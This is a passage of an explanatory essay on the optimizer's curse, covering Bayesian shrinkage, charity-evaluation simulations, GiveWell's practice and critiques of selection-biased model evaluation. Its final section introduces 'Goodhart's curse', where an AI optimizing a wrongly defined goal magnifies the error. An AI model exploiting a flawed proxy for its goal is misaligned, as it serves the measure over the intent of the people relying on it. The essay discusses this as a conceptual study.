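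Luke Muehlhauser, who later worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, presented this method to a wider audience in 2011. His essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the solution "rather straightforward". One reader objected in the comments that the adjusted numbers are still estimates, so picking the highest should bring the problem back, but the mathematics shows why it doesn't.

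### The formula for normal distributions

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. Each estimate V equals the option's true value μ plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ given V is proportional to the prior density of μ times the density of an error of size V − μ:

exp[−(μ − m)²/(2τ²)] × exp[−(V − μ)²/(2σ²)]

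The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. The derivative of the exponent is zero there, which gives

(μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ²

Solving for μ gives the posterior mean:

posterior mean = w × V + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here w is the shrinkage factor from the previous section. It is close to one when the errors are small compared with the true differences between options. When the errors are much larger than those differences, w is roughly τ²/σ², so making the errors ten times as large divides w by about a hundred.

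In titotal's first simulation, τ is 100 lives, σ is 50 and m is zero, so w is 10,000/12,500, or 0.8. Shrinkage therefore reduces an estimate of 250 lives to 200. The true value remains uncertain, with a standard deviation of σ√w, or about 45 lives.

### Why the expected disappointment is zero

The general result requires neither normal distributions nor independent errors. Let V now stand for the whole list of estimates, and give each option i the score E[μ(i) | V], its average true value given that list. The decision maker may choose an option k by any rule that uses only the estimates.

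1. For a given list of estimates, the rule always picks the same option. The average true value of that option, given the list, is simply its score.
2. This holds for every list that could arise, so it also holds on average over all of them: E[μ(k)] = E[score(k)].

If she uses the score as her forecast, her expected disappointment is therefore zero. This would hold even if the rule picked the third-highest score.

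A blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), gives this proof and adds that choosing the highest score also gives the best results on average, which it says Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address. Whatever the estimates are, an option j picked by another rule cannot score higher than the top-scoring option k. Averaging over the estimates gives E[μ(j)] ≤ E[μ(k)]. With the right prior, ranking by posterior mean therefore does at least as well as ranking by the raw estimates.

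The commenter's objection fails because the adjusted estimates are not unbiased in the sense the curse requires. For a charity that saves 200 lives, the raw estimates average 200 and the adjusted ones average 160. For a charity that saves none, both average zero. The proof of the curse assumes that the best option's estimate is right on average, but its adjusted estimate is usually too low.

Smith and Winkler call the key issue "proper conditioning". When the executive decides, she knows the estimates but not the true values. She therefore needs a figure that is right on average across options with estimates like these, but an unbiased estimate is right on average only across repeated studies of the same option.

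### The charities after correction

In titotal's first simulation, the top estimate averages 228 lives (2.04 standard deviations of about 112 lives each), while the chosen intervention saves an average of 183. Multiplying the top estimate by 0.8 also gives 183, which removes the overestimate of 45. Over ten thousand runs, titotal found that the adjusted estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

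The same factor works for any number of interventions, even though the overestimate grows with that number.

| Number of interventions | Average top estimate | Average true value of the top-ranked intervention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 172 | 138 | 34 |
| 30 | 228 | 183 | 45 |
| 100 | 280 | 224 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 362 | 290 | 72 |

The adjustment removes a fifth of the top estimate in every row. Longer lists produce higher top estimates, so the amount removed is larger.

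The correction helps more in the mixed field, where half the interventions are speculative and have errors with a standard deviation of 200 lives. The shrinkage factor for speculative interventions is 10,000/50,000, or 0.2, so one has to score four times as high as a grounded intervention to rank equally.

According to titotal, the evaluator picks a grounded intervention 90% of the time after the correction, whereas she picked a speculative one 93% of the time before it. (The two figures should both be 93%, because the raw speculative estimates are twice as spread out as the grounded ones and the correction exactly reverses that ratio.) She chooses correctly between the top speculative and the top grounded intervention 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

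The corrected ranking also saved more lives in titotal's simulation than any other strategy. By the formulas above, it saves about 157 lives on average, compared with about 89 for the raw ranking and 155 for always funding the top grounded intervention. Nearly all of the gain over the raw ranking comes from no longer being misled by speculative estimates. The other two lives come from the few runs in which a speculative intervention's estimate is so high that it still ranks first after being cut to a fifth.

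### Karnofsky's case against literal expected values

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached the same formula while arguing against donors who ranked charities by rough calculations of the good done per dollar, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Coverage Critic (2019) notes that he never mentioned the optimizer's curse by name. In one of his examples, someone who takes a wild guess literally should let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit to save the child, because she guesses that giving the $1,000 to medical research would save two lives.

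His simplest example compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. With the same settings, the restaurants would score

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97 and (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66)/210 = 4.70

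This is the shrinkage formula with w = n/(n + 10), where n is the number of real reviews. Karnofsky pointed out that the site gave no formal reason for choosing ten, but the normal model gives a way to calculate the number of imaginary reviews. The error variance of a beer's average rating is the variance among reviews of that beer divided by n, so the right number of imaginary reviews is the variance among reviews of the same beer divided by the variance in true quality between beers.

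Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics for charities. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a charity's estimated value is 10. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, so that the true value could easily be 0, the adjusted value is only about 0.1.

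Karnofsky applied this result to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people otherwise. Some people reason that even if such a claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless, the remaining 0.01% justifies paying. By that method, a claim worth a million units still counts for 100. But if the estimate is X and its error also has a standard deviation of X, the formula gives

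X/(X² + 1)

A claim of a million units is then worth slightly less than a millionth of a unit, and larger claims are worth even less.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, one of the groups Karnofsky criticized, replied in the comments. He agreed that estimates should be adjusted toward a prior, but said that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is right for the mugging case. Karnofsky's result depends on the choice of distribution, because a normal prior makes enormous true values practically impossible. Ord also thought the post confused whether donors should maximize expected value with whether they had calculated it correctly. He argued that few people dispute the first in such decisions, so the real complaint was about the calculation.

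Where a normal prior is reasonable, the formula still implies, for example, that independent evidence is valuable even when it only repeats an earlier figure. If four independent analyses of a speculative charity each have an error of 200 lives, their average has an error of 100, so the shrinkage factor rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

In a follow-up post, GiveWell argued that it can be rational to require a minimum estimated value and then focus on how robust the evidence is. The formula shows how this can be rational. If the error is always a fixed fraction c of the estimate X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + c²X²), which peaks at 1/(2c) when X is 1/c. Beyond that point, raising the estimate lowers the adjusted value. Halving the relative error c doubles the maximum adjusted value.

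Karnofsky himself doubted that anyone could quantify the prior for a charity, and he relied largely on intuition. It isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and the averages aren't known anyway.

### Learning the prior from the options

When there are many similar options, their estimates contain information about the prior. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ², so an evaluator who knows σ² can subtract it to estimate τ². If the 30 estimates have a variance of 12,500 and the errors have a variance of 2,500, the true values have a variance of about 10,000, and w is about 0.8. Estimating the prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes.

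The method works less well when most of the variation is error. A variance calculated from 30 normal draws is typically off by about a quarter, which in this example would put w between 0.73 and 0.84. For the 15 speculative interventions, the estimates have a variance of about 50,000, of which error accounts for 40,000, and the calculated variance is typically off by almost 19,000. Subtracting the error variance could easily give a negative number, in which case the evaluator would see no evidence that these interventions differ at all.

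A famous result in statistics supports shrinkage without assuming any prior. Berger (2025) recounts that James and Stein showed in 1960 that with three or more unknown values, the raw estimates are not the best available. Measure p estimates in units of the standard deviation of their error, and let S be the sum of their squares. Multiplying every estimate by

1 − (p − 2)/S

gives a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. In the charity example, the average squared estimate is 12,500/2,500 = 5, so S is about 150 and the factor is 1 − 28/150, or 0.81. That is almost exactly the factor an evaluator would use if she knew the prior.

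Hierarchical models express the same idea in fully Bayesian terms. The decision maker treats the prior's mean, and often its spread, as unknown and puts a further prior on them. Gelman's paper on decision trees and Smith and Winkler's paper both use such models. Each estimate then shrinks toward a value between the decision maker's initial guess and the average of all the estimates. A company that expected its projects to be worth $10 million, but whose 30 estimates average $15 million, would shrink each estimate toward a value between the two. The more projects there are, the closer that value is to $15 million.

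Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford University, used a method that doesn't require estimating the prior at all. His paper *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) starts from a formula that Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956. If f(V) is the density of all the estimates and the errors are normal with variance σ², then

posterior mean = V + σ² × (slope of log f at V)

The derivation starts from f(V), which is the average, over all true values μ, of the normal error density at V − μ. Differentiating that density with respect to V multiplies it by (μ − V)/σ². Dividing the slope of f by f therefore gives the average of (μ − V)/σ² given V, which is the posterior mean minus V, all divided by σ². Solving for the posterior mean gives the formula.

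Near the top of a list, options become rarer as the estimates rise, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. It does so because an estimate there is more likely to belong to one of the many worse options with a lucky error than to one of the few better options with an unlucky error. In the charity example, the slope of log f is −V/12,500. Multiplying by 2,500 gives a correction of −0.2V, so the posterior mean is again 0.8V.

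The formula also covers cases where shrinking every estimate by the same proportion would be wrong. Efron tested it on groups of 1,000 options whose true values followed an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of one. According to García Rasines's *Selective Inference*, Efron approximated log f by fitting a smooth curve to the estimates, then corrected the 20 largest estimates in each group. The corrected estimates were centred much closer to the true values than the raw estimates were. With this prior, the right correction for a very high estimate is to subtract almost exactly one, however high the estimate is.

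Geneticists face the same problem when they test huge numbers of DNA variants and report those with the strongest apparent effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts Efron's approach with a common method that corrects each variant without using data from the others. Hierarchical models require more judgment because, according to Hayashi (2025), the choice of prior, and of the prior on that prior, strongly affects their results.

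### Whether Bayesians need to correct for selection

The shrinkage factor depends on the spread of the true values and of the errors, but not on the number of options. An evaluator would lower an estimate of 228 to 183 whether it was for the only intervention she studied or was the highest of 30 estimates.

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian's conclusions already take all the data into account, so they are the same whether she chose an option in advance or because of its high estimate. Classical statisticians insist on correcting for selection. They would reject the Bayesian's answer when the prior is very wide, because it is almost the same as the classical answer without any correction. Dawid found nothing illogical in the Bayesian position, but he suspected that the usual convenient priors contain an "unreasonable determinism".

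Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked the claim with a simulation of drug testing. Each of 1,000 runs had ten treatments, with true effects of variance one and errors of variance four, so the shrinkage factor w was 0.2. Senn picked a treatment at random in half the runs and the one with the highest measured effect in the other half. When he plotted true effects against measured ones, the slope was 0.19 for the random treatments and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measured effects, but their true effects were on average the same as those of randomly picked treatments with the same measured effect.

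This is because fixing a prior assumes a great deal of knowledge. Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, drew samples of true values from a normal distribution and found that even 1,000 draws did not reproduce its shape especially well. Someone who states the prior's mean, spread and exact shape acts as if she had already seen thousands of treatments, each measured almost perfectly, so she learns practically nothing new from nine more noisy measurements. This is also true of a wide prior. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, observes that priors that are vague about the quantity in question are still "infinitely informative about themselves."

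Senn therefore considered a hierarchical model in which the treatments are related compounds from one chemical class, and each compound's true effect varies around an unknown class average. In his example, the errors have half the variance of the true effects, the top compound measures 3 and the others average 1. A fixed prior centred on zero gives the top compound a score of 2. In the hierarchical model, the score depends on how much of the true variation lies within the class and how many compounds there are.

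| Share of true variation that lies within the class | Score of the top compound out of 5 | Score of the top compound out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 25% | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the compounds are nearly the same, the other measurements indicate that a measurement of 3 is mostly error, and the score falls toward their average. If the compounds differ more, the good results of the others mainly suggest that the whole class is better than expected, and the score can rise above 2. The number of compounds now matters, as classical statisticians expect. But once the evaluator has taken all the measurements into account, knowing that a compound's measurement is the largest adds no information.

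A Bayesian must always correct for selection when it acts on repeated measurements of one true value. Suppose an analyst makes ten independent estimates of the same project's value and gives the executive only the highest. On average, that estimate is too high by 1.54 standard deviations of the error, and the executive would be wrong to treat it as a single ordinary study. García Rasines's lecture notes, which follow work by Daniel Yekutieli, distinguish this case from selection among many true values. A university that admits students with high exam marks can estimate each student's ability in the usual Bayesian way. But if it used only the admitted students' marks to estimate the average ability at the school they came from, it would have to allow for the marks of students it did not admit.

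### An average over the prior

The proof that average disappointment is zero averages over the true values as well as the errors. The result therefore holds over a long series of decisions whose true values follow the prior, but not for every particular set of options.

If the evaluator uses the factor 0.8 but all 30 interventions on this year's list save no lives, the top estimate averages 102 and the adjusted one 82, so she overestimates the winner by an average of 82 lives. If one intervention instead saves 400 lives and the other 29 save none, that one almost always has the top estimate. Its adjusted estimate averages 320, so she underestimates it by an average of 80. Over many lists drawn from the prior, the overestimates and underestimates balance out.

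Learning the prior from the list would help when all the interventions are worthless, because the estimates would then vary no more than their errors, so the James–Stein factor would typically be close to zero. But with the single outstanding intervention, the factor would be about 0.7, and the adjusted estimate would fall to around 280, further from the truth than before. James and Stein's guarantee of lower error applies to the total across the whole list, so the estimate for the most unusual option can still get worse.

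Selection also makes the accuracy of the results depend more on the true value. In an example from García Rasines, an analyst calculates ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, but reports only those for which the estimate was above zero. Averaged over the prior, the reported ranges still contain the true value 90% of the time. But if the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the reported ranges never extend as low as −1, so they always miss when the true value is −1.

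The guarantee depends on the prior being right, as a very wide prior shows. If the evaluator assumes that true effects have a standard deviation of 10,000 lives, w is almost exactly one and she hardly adjusts the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* asks how this can be free of disappointment when it is practically the same as using the raw estimates. If true effects did vary that much, the top intervention would usually be far ahead of the others, so errors would rarely change the ranking and the expected overestimate would be only about half a life. But if their standard deviation is actually 100, she overestimates the winner by about 45 lives. In a comment accompanying Senn's 2013 post, Dawid warns that selecting the best result can make Bayesian conclusions "enormously" more sensitive to the prior.

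### What correct shrinkage leaves unchanged

Even with exactly the right prior, shrinkage adds no information about the options. It also leaves the order of equally reliable options unchanged, so in titotal's first simulation the evaluator funds the same intervention as she would without shrinkage. On average, that intervention still saves about 21 fewer lives than the best intervention on the list would have.

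In the mixed field, shrinkage changes how the grounded interventions rank against the speculative ones, but not the order within each group. If the speculative intervention with the luckiest error had the highest estimate in its group before the correction, it still has the highest afterward. The evaluator also still chooses wrongly between the top interventions from the two groups a quarter of the time.

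Better measurements can recover some of this loss. If she halved the error in the first simulation, from 50 lives to 25, the chosen intervention would save about 198 lives on average instead of 183.

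## The view that the prior is too poorly known to do the work

Shrinkage requires knowing how much the true values vary and how large the errors typically are, and nobody can look up either figure. Christian Smith worked as a research analyst at GiveWell, mostly as the point person on its main cost-effectiveness analyses. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a 2019 essay on his site Coverage Critic, he argues that these figures are missing in just the cases where the curse is worst.

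He doesn't dispute the mathematics, and he thinks Smith and Winkler's method may be excellent for an organization with plenty of past data on both its estimates and the measured results. An oil company that has drilled hundreds of wells, for example, could compare each forecast with what the well produced. Funders of charities usually can't do this, because few programmes have had their impact rigorously measured, most funding decisions involve no explicit estimate that anyone could check later, and new causes have no track record. titotal adds that where good records do exist, the uncertainty tends to be small anyway.

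The essay takes its title from *Wrong-way reductions*, a page on David Chapman's site Meaningness about the fallacy of replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder or even impossible to solve. Christian Smith thinks Bayesian correction does this to the problem of choosing charities. The correction would work if people had a well-founded prior, but they mostly don't, so they invent one.

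He doubts that the invented figures mean much. When he tries to put a probability on whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) arriving in his lifetime, he first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. Assuming that all possibilities are equally likely works in some cases, such as looking for a friend who is in a café one block to the left or right, but he says that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." If a vitamin works well at one dose and a charity wants to give three times as much, he thinks it would be dangerous to assume that the benefit is as likely to rise more than proportionally as less. It would be better to ask someone who knows about vitamins.

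Christian Smith also criticizes Karnofsky's proposal to rely on an intuitive prior. He argues that Karnofsky can put his prior into the formula if he can describe it, and sees no reason to call the result Bayesian rather than ordinary critical thinking if he can't. Smith advises favouring options that look good under several different models, funding projects whose results soon become visible, and learning more about the subject, but he offers no formula.

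### The Bayesian replies

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* drew 61 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. The most persistent critic answered that people can simply specify a prior. He said that an atheist who gives God a 2% chance of existing is stating the odds at which they would bet. In Bayesian theory, new evidence should also change a poorly grounded probability like this one much more than it changes the odds of a coin toss. For example, after three heads in a row, someone who had already tossed the coin thousands of times and found it fair should still expect heads half the time, but someone who began by considering every bias equally likely should expect heads 80% of the time.

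The critic also pointed out that decision rules that don't use probabilities are subject to the curse too. Suppose a funder judges 30 mediocre charities by ten models, and each charity has an independent 50% chance of passing each model. A charity will pass five models on average, but the one that passes the most will pass about eight. Funding every option that passes a threshold causes a similar problem, called the "satisficer's curse".

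He then asked which advice applies to people who pick the best-looking project but not to people who evaluate projects picked at random. Using several models and learning more would help both groups. Christian Smith replied that the first group should be willing to spend much more on such checks when the uncertainty is large.

The Bayesians are right that declining to choose a prior doesn't avoid the problem. Ranking options by their raw estimates amounts to using a shrinkage factor of one, as if the estimates had no errors. But this doesn't show which factor to use instead. Another commenter asked what to do when several priors seem equally reasonable and favour different actions. Putting a further prior on those priors only creates another prior to choose. The critic answered that every system of reasoning rests on unproven assumptions, which is true but doesn't help a donor decide between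 two charities.

People who know little also tend to shrink their estimates too little because, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes, they usually express their ignorance as a prior that is wider than the real distribution. With an error of 200 lives and a true spread of 100, an estimate of 400 should shrink to 80. An evaluator who cautiously assumes a spread of 200 would shrink it only to 200.

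### GiveWell's practice

GiveWell called the curse a real threat but did not adopt a formula to correct for it. In a 2019 reply that a commenter copied into the thread, it said it had spent some time the year before looking for a way to adjust its models and had found nothing promising. It did "not see high-return ways to address" the curse beyond deepening and questioning its research. For deworming, that meant asking its senior adviser David Roodman for an independent assessment, talking to sceptical researchers and funding studies that might prove GiveWell wrong.

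The question came up again in 2022, when GiveWell held a contest for critics of its work. Noah Haber won one of two $20,000 first prizes for an essay urging it to model the uncertainty in every input and rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the resulting distribution. GiveWell declined in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), arguing that it already lowers doubtful inputs before they enter the model, so a second penalty would push its figures below what it believes.

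The largest of these adjustments concerns deworming. A long-term follow-up of a randomized trial found that treated children later earned 10% more a year. GiveWell multiplies this by 0.13, leaving 1.3%, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large next to the small effects on schooling and other intermediate outcomes. GiveWell multiplies the estimated effect of vitamin A supplements by 0.74 and makes little or no adjustment to the results of trials of seasonal malaria medicine. It considers this approach Bayesian in spirit but doesn't write down any priors.

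If 0.13 were a shrinkage factor with a prior mean of zero, it would imply errors about 2.6 times as large as the spread of true effects. A ratio of 2 would give a factor of 0.2 and an estimated income gain of 2%, while a ratio of 3 would give a factor of 0.1 and a gain of 1%. A modest disagreement about the ratio could therefore double the apparent value of deworming. GiveWell concedes that it could be correcting too much or too little and can't find out, because it never observes the true effect.

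It also found places where it had not been sceptical enough. It estimated mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide in each country by averaging laboratory tests, whose results in many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. Based on these averages, it reduced its estimate of bed nets' value by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, so it may have sent too little money to Chad.

titotal isn't fully convinced by GiveWell's defence. If two programmes receive the same scrutiny and one remains much more uncertain, GiveWell seems to treat their estimates as equally valid, which could still favour the uncertain one. This would not matter if every adjusted figure were a true posterior mean, since such figures need no further correction for selection. The objection therefore depends on whether GiveWell's informal discounts are large enough, which neither side can measure. In the comments on titotal's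 post, one reader preferred to combine several perspectives, as GiveWell does, on the grounds that successful forecasters work this way. Another replied that the evidence for this comes from averaging predictions, not from combining decisions.

GiveWell has since begun collecting some of the data that Christian Smith said were missing. In a June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*, its staff compared what they had expected from four past grants with what they now think happened.

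| Grant | What GiveWell expected | What it found later |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for parents who have their children vaccinated, Nigeria | About 4,000 deaths averted | About 8,000, mainly because costs were half as high |
| Chlorine dispensers at water points | About half the people using them | About a sixth |
| Malaria nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | About 25% lower child mortality | Very close to that |
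| Help with supplying a pneumonia medicine, Tanzania | A larger supply of the medicine | Cost-effectiveness about as expected |

Alex Cohen, who leads the team behind these reviews, concluded that the estimates are "pretty noisy". The four cases show no general tendency to disappoint, but they are too few to reveal one, and GiveWell picked them for a webinar. The later figures are also partly estimates. GiveWell has no new trial showing how many deaths the vaccination grant prevented, so it combined the new cost and enrolment data with older evidence.

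### How much a wrong error size matters

In titotal's model, true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives. The value assigned to an intervention with an estimate of 400 lives then depends heavily on how large the evaluator thinks the error in that estimate is.

| Assumed standard deviation of the error | Shrinkage factor | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 320 |
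| 100 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 150 | 0.31 | 123 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 80 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 24 |

An evaluator who thinks the error is 50 when it is 200 will therefore expect four times as much as she should. She may also choose the wrong intervention. If a well-studied alternative has an adjusted estimate of 120, she should prefer the first intervention when its error is 150 and the alternative when it is 160, but few people could tell those two errors apart.

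The estimates alone can't show how much to shrink them, because their variance is the sum of the variance in true values and the variance of the errors. Suppose a group of speculative interventions has estimates with a standard deviation of 447 lives. The true values could have a standard deviation of 400 and the errors 200, in which case each estimate should be multiplied by 0.8. The same estimates fit equally well with standard deviations of 100 for the true values and 436 for the errors, and then the factor is 0.05. An estimate of 800 lives would shrink to 640 in the first case and 40 in the second.

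Differences between independent repeat studies of the same intervention can help show how large the errors are. But if all the studies share a mistaken assumption, their results will agree and the error will look smaller than it is.

A rough correction can still be much better than none. In the mixed field, an evaluator who used a factor of 0.4 for the speculative interventions, twice the right value, would pick from each group half the time and save about 137 lives on average. Using the raw estimates would save 89 and using the right factor would save 157, so the rough correction achieves about 70% of the possible improvement.

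Being very sceptical whenever they are unsure works for evaluators only if the speculative interventions really differ from one another as little as the grounded ones do. The next table shows the average number of lives saved under three rules, with the speculative errors always at 200. The second rule uses a factor of 0.2 for speculative interventions and 0.8 for grounded ones.

| Rule | Speculative true effects have a spread of 100 | Speculative true effects have a spread of 400 |
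|---|---|---|
| Fund the highest raw estimate | 89 | 621 |
| Shrink, then fund the highest | 157 | 457 |
| Always fund the top grounded intervention | 155 | 155 |

In the second column, the evaluator who shrinks too much loses about 164 lives compared with one who doesn't shrink at all, and the one who refuses to consider speculative interventions loses far more. The dispute between Christian Smith and his critics is hardest to resolve here because the best rule depends on how much speculative projects truly vary, and those projects have the fewest measured results.

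### Options with the wrong reliability label

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that Smith and Winkler's remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect variance estimates. If either has a large flaw somewhere, he argues, a search through very many options can be expected to find it and magnify its effect.

We can test this by adding labelling mistakes to titotal's model. Suppose 10% of the interventions labelled "grounded" are really speculative, with errors of 200 instead of 50. Of 100,000 interventions with this label, the number of each type scoring above 300 is as follows.

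1. Of the 90,000 that really are grounded, 0.365% score above 300, which makes about 328.
2. Of the 10,000 mislabelled ones, 8.99% score above 300, which makes about 899.
3. The mislabelled ones therefore make up 899 of 1,227, or about 73%.

The evaluator multiplies all these scores by 0.8, because she trusts the label. The table shows what happens as she raises the minimum score.

| Minimum score | Share that is mislabelled | Average forecast after shrinkage | Average true value |
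|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 140 | 116 |
| 200 | 36% | 218 | 149 |
| 300 | 73% | 308 | 131 |
| 400 | 96% | 389 | 108 |

Yudkowsky's claim holds in this model. Raising the bar from 200 to 400 increases her forecast by 171 lives but lowers the average result by 41. Longer lists have a similar effect, since she would need about 80 interventions with this label to expect one score above 300 and about 260 to expect one above 400.

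This doesn't hold for every flaw, however, because a search magnifies the flaws that make some options look better than others. If the evaluator underestimates all errors by the same factor, and the interventions are otherwise alike, her forecasts are too high but her ranking stays the same. If she mistakenly labels a grounded intervention "speculative", she multiplies its score by 0.2 and it will rarely come near the top. She then loses a good option, and the mistake is harder to notice because she has no result to compare with her forecast.

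A Bayesian can also allow for flaws she anticipates. If she knew that 10% of the labels were wrong, she would prefer an intervention that scores 270, which should save about 162 lives, to one that scores 400, which should save about 111. Yudkowsky's argument applies to flaws she didn't think of or whose frequency she underestimated.

GiveWell's evaluation of chlorine dispensers is an example. Evidence Action, the charity running the dispensers, monitored their use. GiveWell had checked the monitoring protocol and thought it understood the results. Then a separate study in Kenya found far less chlorine in people's water. According to GiveWell, follow-up checks suggested that fieldworkers had departed from the protocol, for example in how they chose households and read the chlorine tests. Three or four such biases multiplied into a large overestimate. A calculation based on the size of the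 original survey would not have included these biases.

### When the form of the model is wrong

Errors from misspecification are especially easy to underestimate. In the earlier example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, more data of the same kind would never reveal the problem.

Imagine a treatment whose dose t can be anything from 0 to 1. Its benefit rises in a straight line from zero to a maximum M at some dose t₀, then falls in a straight line back to zero at a dose of 1. Researchers give people random doses, spread evenly over the whole range, and observe the benefits without any noise. They have unlimited data. They then fit a straight line through the origin, benefit = βt. The slope with the smallest squared error is

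β = E[t × benefit]/E[t²] = [(1 + t₀)M/6]/(1/3) = (1 + t₀)M/2

Since the line always rises, the model recommends the maximum dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is (1 + t₀)M/2 but the true benefit is zero.

With t₀ = 0.99 and M = 100, the predicted benefit is 99.5. The model is still very accurate on average, with a mean squared error of M²(1 − t₀)(3 + t₀)/12, or about 33, so it explains about 96% of the variation in benefits. A common calibration check would also show little error. Among the tenth of people with the highest doses, the model predicts an average benefit of 94.5, and the actual average is 90.9. The large errors affect only the 1% of people with doses above 0.99, and the optimizer picks a dose from that range.

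Splitting the sample doesn't help, because both halves contain unlimited data and give the same line. Shrinkage based on the sampling error doesn't help either, because with unlimited data that error is zero, so the shrinkage factor is one and the forecast stays at 99.5. An evaluator would have to allow for the possibility that the line is the wrong shape, which the usual error calculation leaves out.

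Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They needed it because the example has only one variable, and models with many variables leave more room for such errors.

Their second example uses a model of the right form. Refugees go to one of two towns, A or B, and each unit of a personal trait x improves their outcomes by b, whichever town they go to. Almost everyone in the data went to B, so an effect of x in both towns fits the data about as well as an effect only in B. The researchers fit the model by ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to avoid fitting noise. The penalty is smallest when the model assigns half of b to an effect in both towns and half to an extra effect in B.

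For people in B, the two halves add up to b, so the predictions are right. For people in A, the model includes only half the effect, so it overestimates outcomes for anyone whose x is below average. An optimizer sends those people to A, and the predicted gain is about 0.2b per refugee, averaged over everyone, when the true gain is zero. If one unit of x is worth 10 points, the predicted gain is 2 points.

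Ridge regression is itself a form of shrinkage, and gives the same answer as a Bayesian analysis with a normal prior centred on zero for every coefficient. In this example, that prior produces the false gain, because it treats the two explanations as equally plausible when only one is true. With enough data from A the error would disappear, but until then new samples of the same kind would keep reproducing it.

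### Refugee matching

To find out how often researchers evaluate decisions in this way, the three searched the journal *Management Science* for papers from 2015 to 2024 that fitted a model to data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. Of the 55 they found, 53 calculated the improvement from a model instead of from observed outcomes, and 35 of these had used the same model to choose the decision. Twenty-five defended their results by citing the model's accuracy and 19 by citing its stability. Only nine reported a confidence interval, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimization. The sample came from a keyword search of one journal, so it can't give a rate for the whole field.

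Resettlement agencies assign thousands of refugees to cities, and two research teams had proposed using predicted employment to choose the city. The teams reported employment gains of 22% to 75%, calculated with their own models. Bastani and colleagues simulated this assignment problem with 43 locations. Half of a refugee's chance of finding work depended on personal traits and half on the location, and no trait mattered more in one place than in another. With every location full, reassigning people could therefore change who found work but not how many did.

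Researchers trained models on 33,000 imaginary refugees, used them to assign another 1,000, and repeated the exercise 250 times. The true gain from the assignments was zero, but the method from one of the original studies produced estimated gains of around 60%, with the size varying by type of model. Re-evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data reduced the false gains in some cases but didn't reliably remove them. The method can therefore produce a large estimated gain whether or not there is a real one, though the researchers stress that this doesn't prove the real assignments useless.

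The paper recommends against using a model to fill in unobserved outcomes when judging a policy, however accurate the model seems. The alternative is inverse probability weighting, which counts only the refugees who went where the policy would have sent them and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to go there. If the original assignment was random with known probabilities and the policy was chosen on other data, the estimate is right on average even when the prediction model is wrong. But this method needs a lot of data. With 43 equally large locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match the policy's assignment by chance. The paper therefore also suggests methods that look for policies whose gain can be shown statistically, or that choose among a smaller set of simple policies.

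After Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to one of the refugee-matching teams, the team applied such methods to the real data. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), Bansak, Paulson and colleagues used inverse probability weighting and several variants that combine it with a model. They report that the estimated gains in the United States stayed about the same size in every version and were statistically significant in most. These gains may well be real, although the original method could not have distinguished them from imaginary ones.

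## The view that shrinkage cannot correct an error in the AI's goal

If designers define an AI's goal wrongly, the AI could choose badly even if it correctly estimates how well every option serves that goal. Yudkowsky argues that optimization magnifies such mistakes and that shrinkage can't remove them. He coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for this problem and explains it in an entry of that name on Arbital, a website of technical explanations.

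The name combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its usual form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One of Yudkowsky's examples is IBM, which once paid programmers for each line of code they wrote. Paying programmers this way makes the number of lines an even worse measure of their productivity than it was before.

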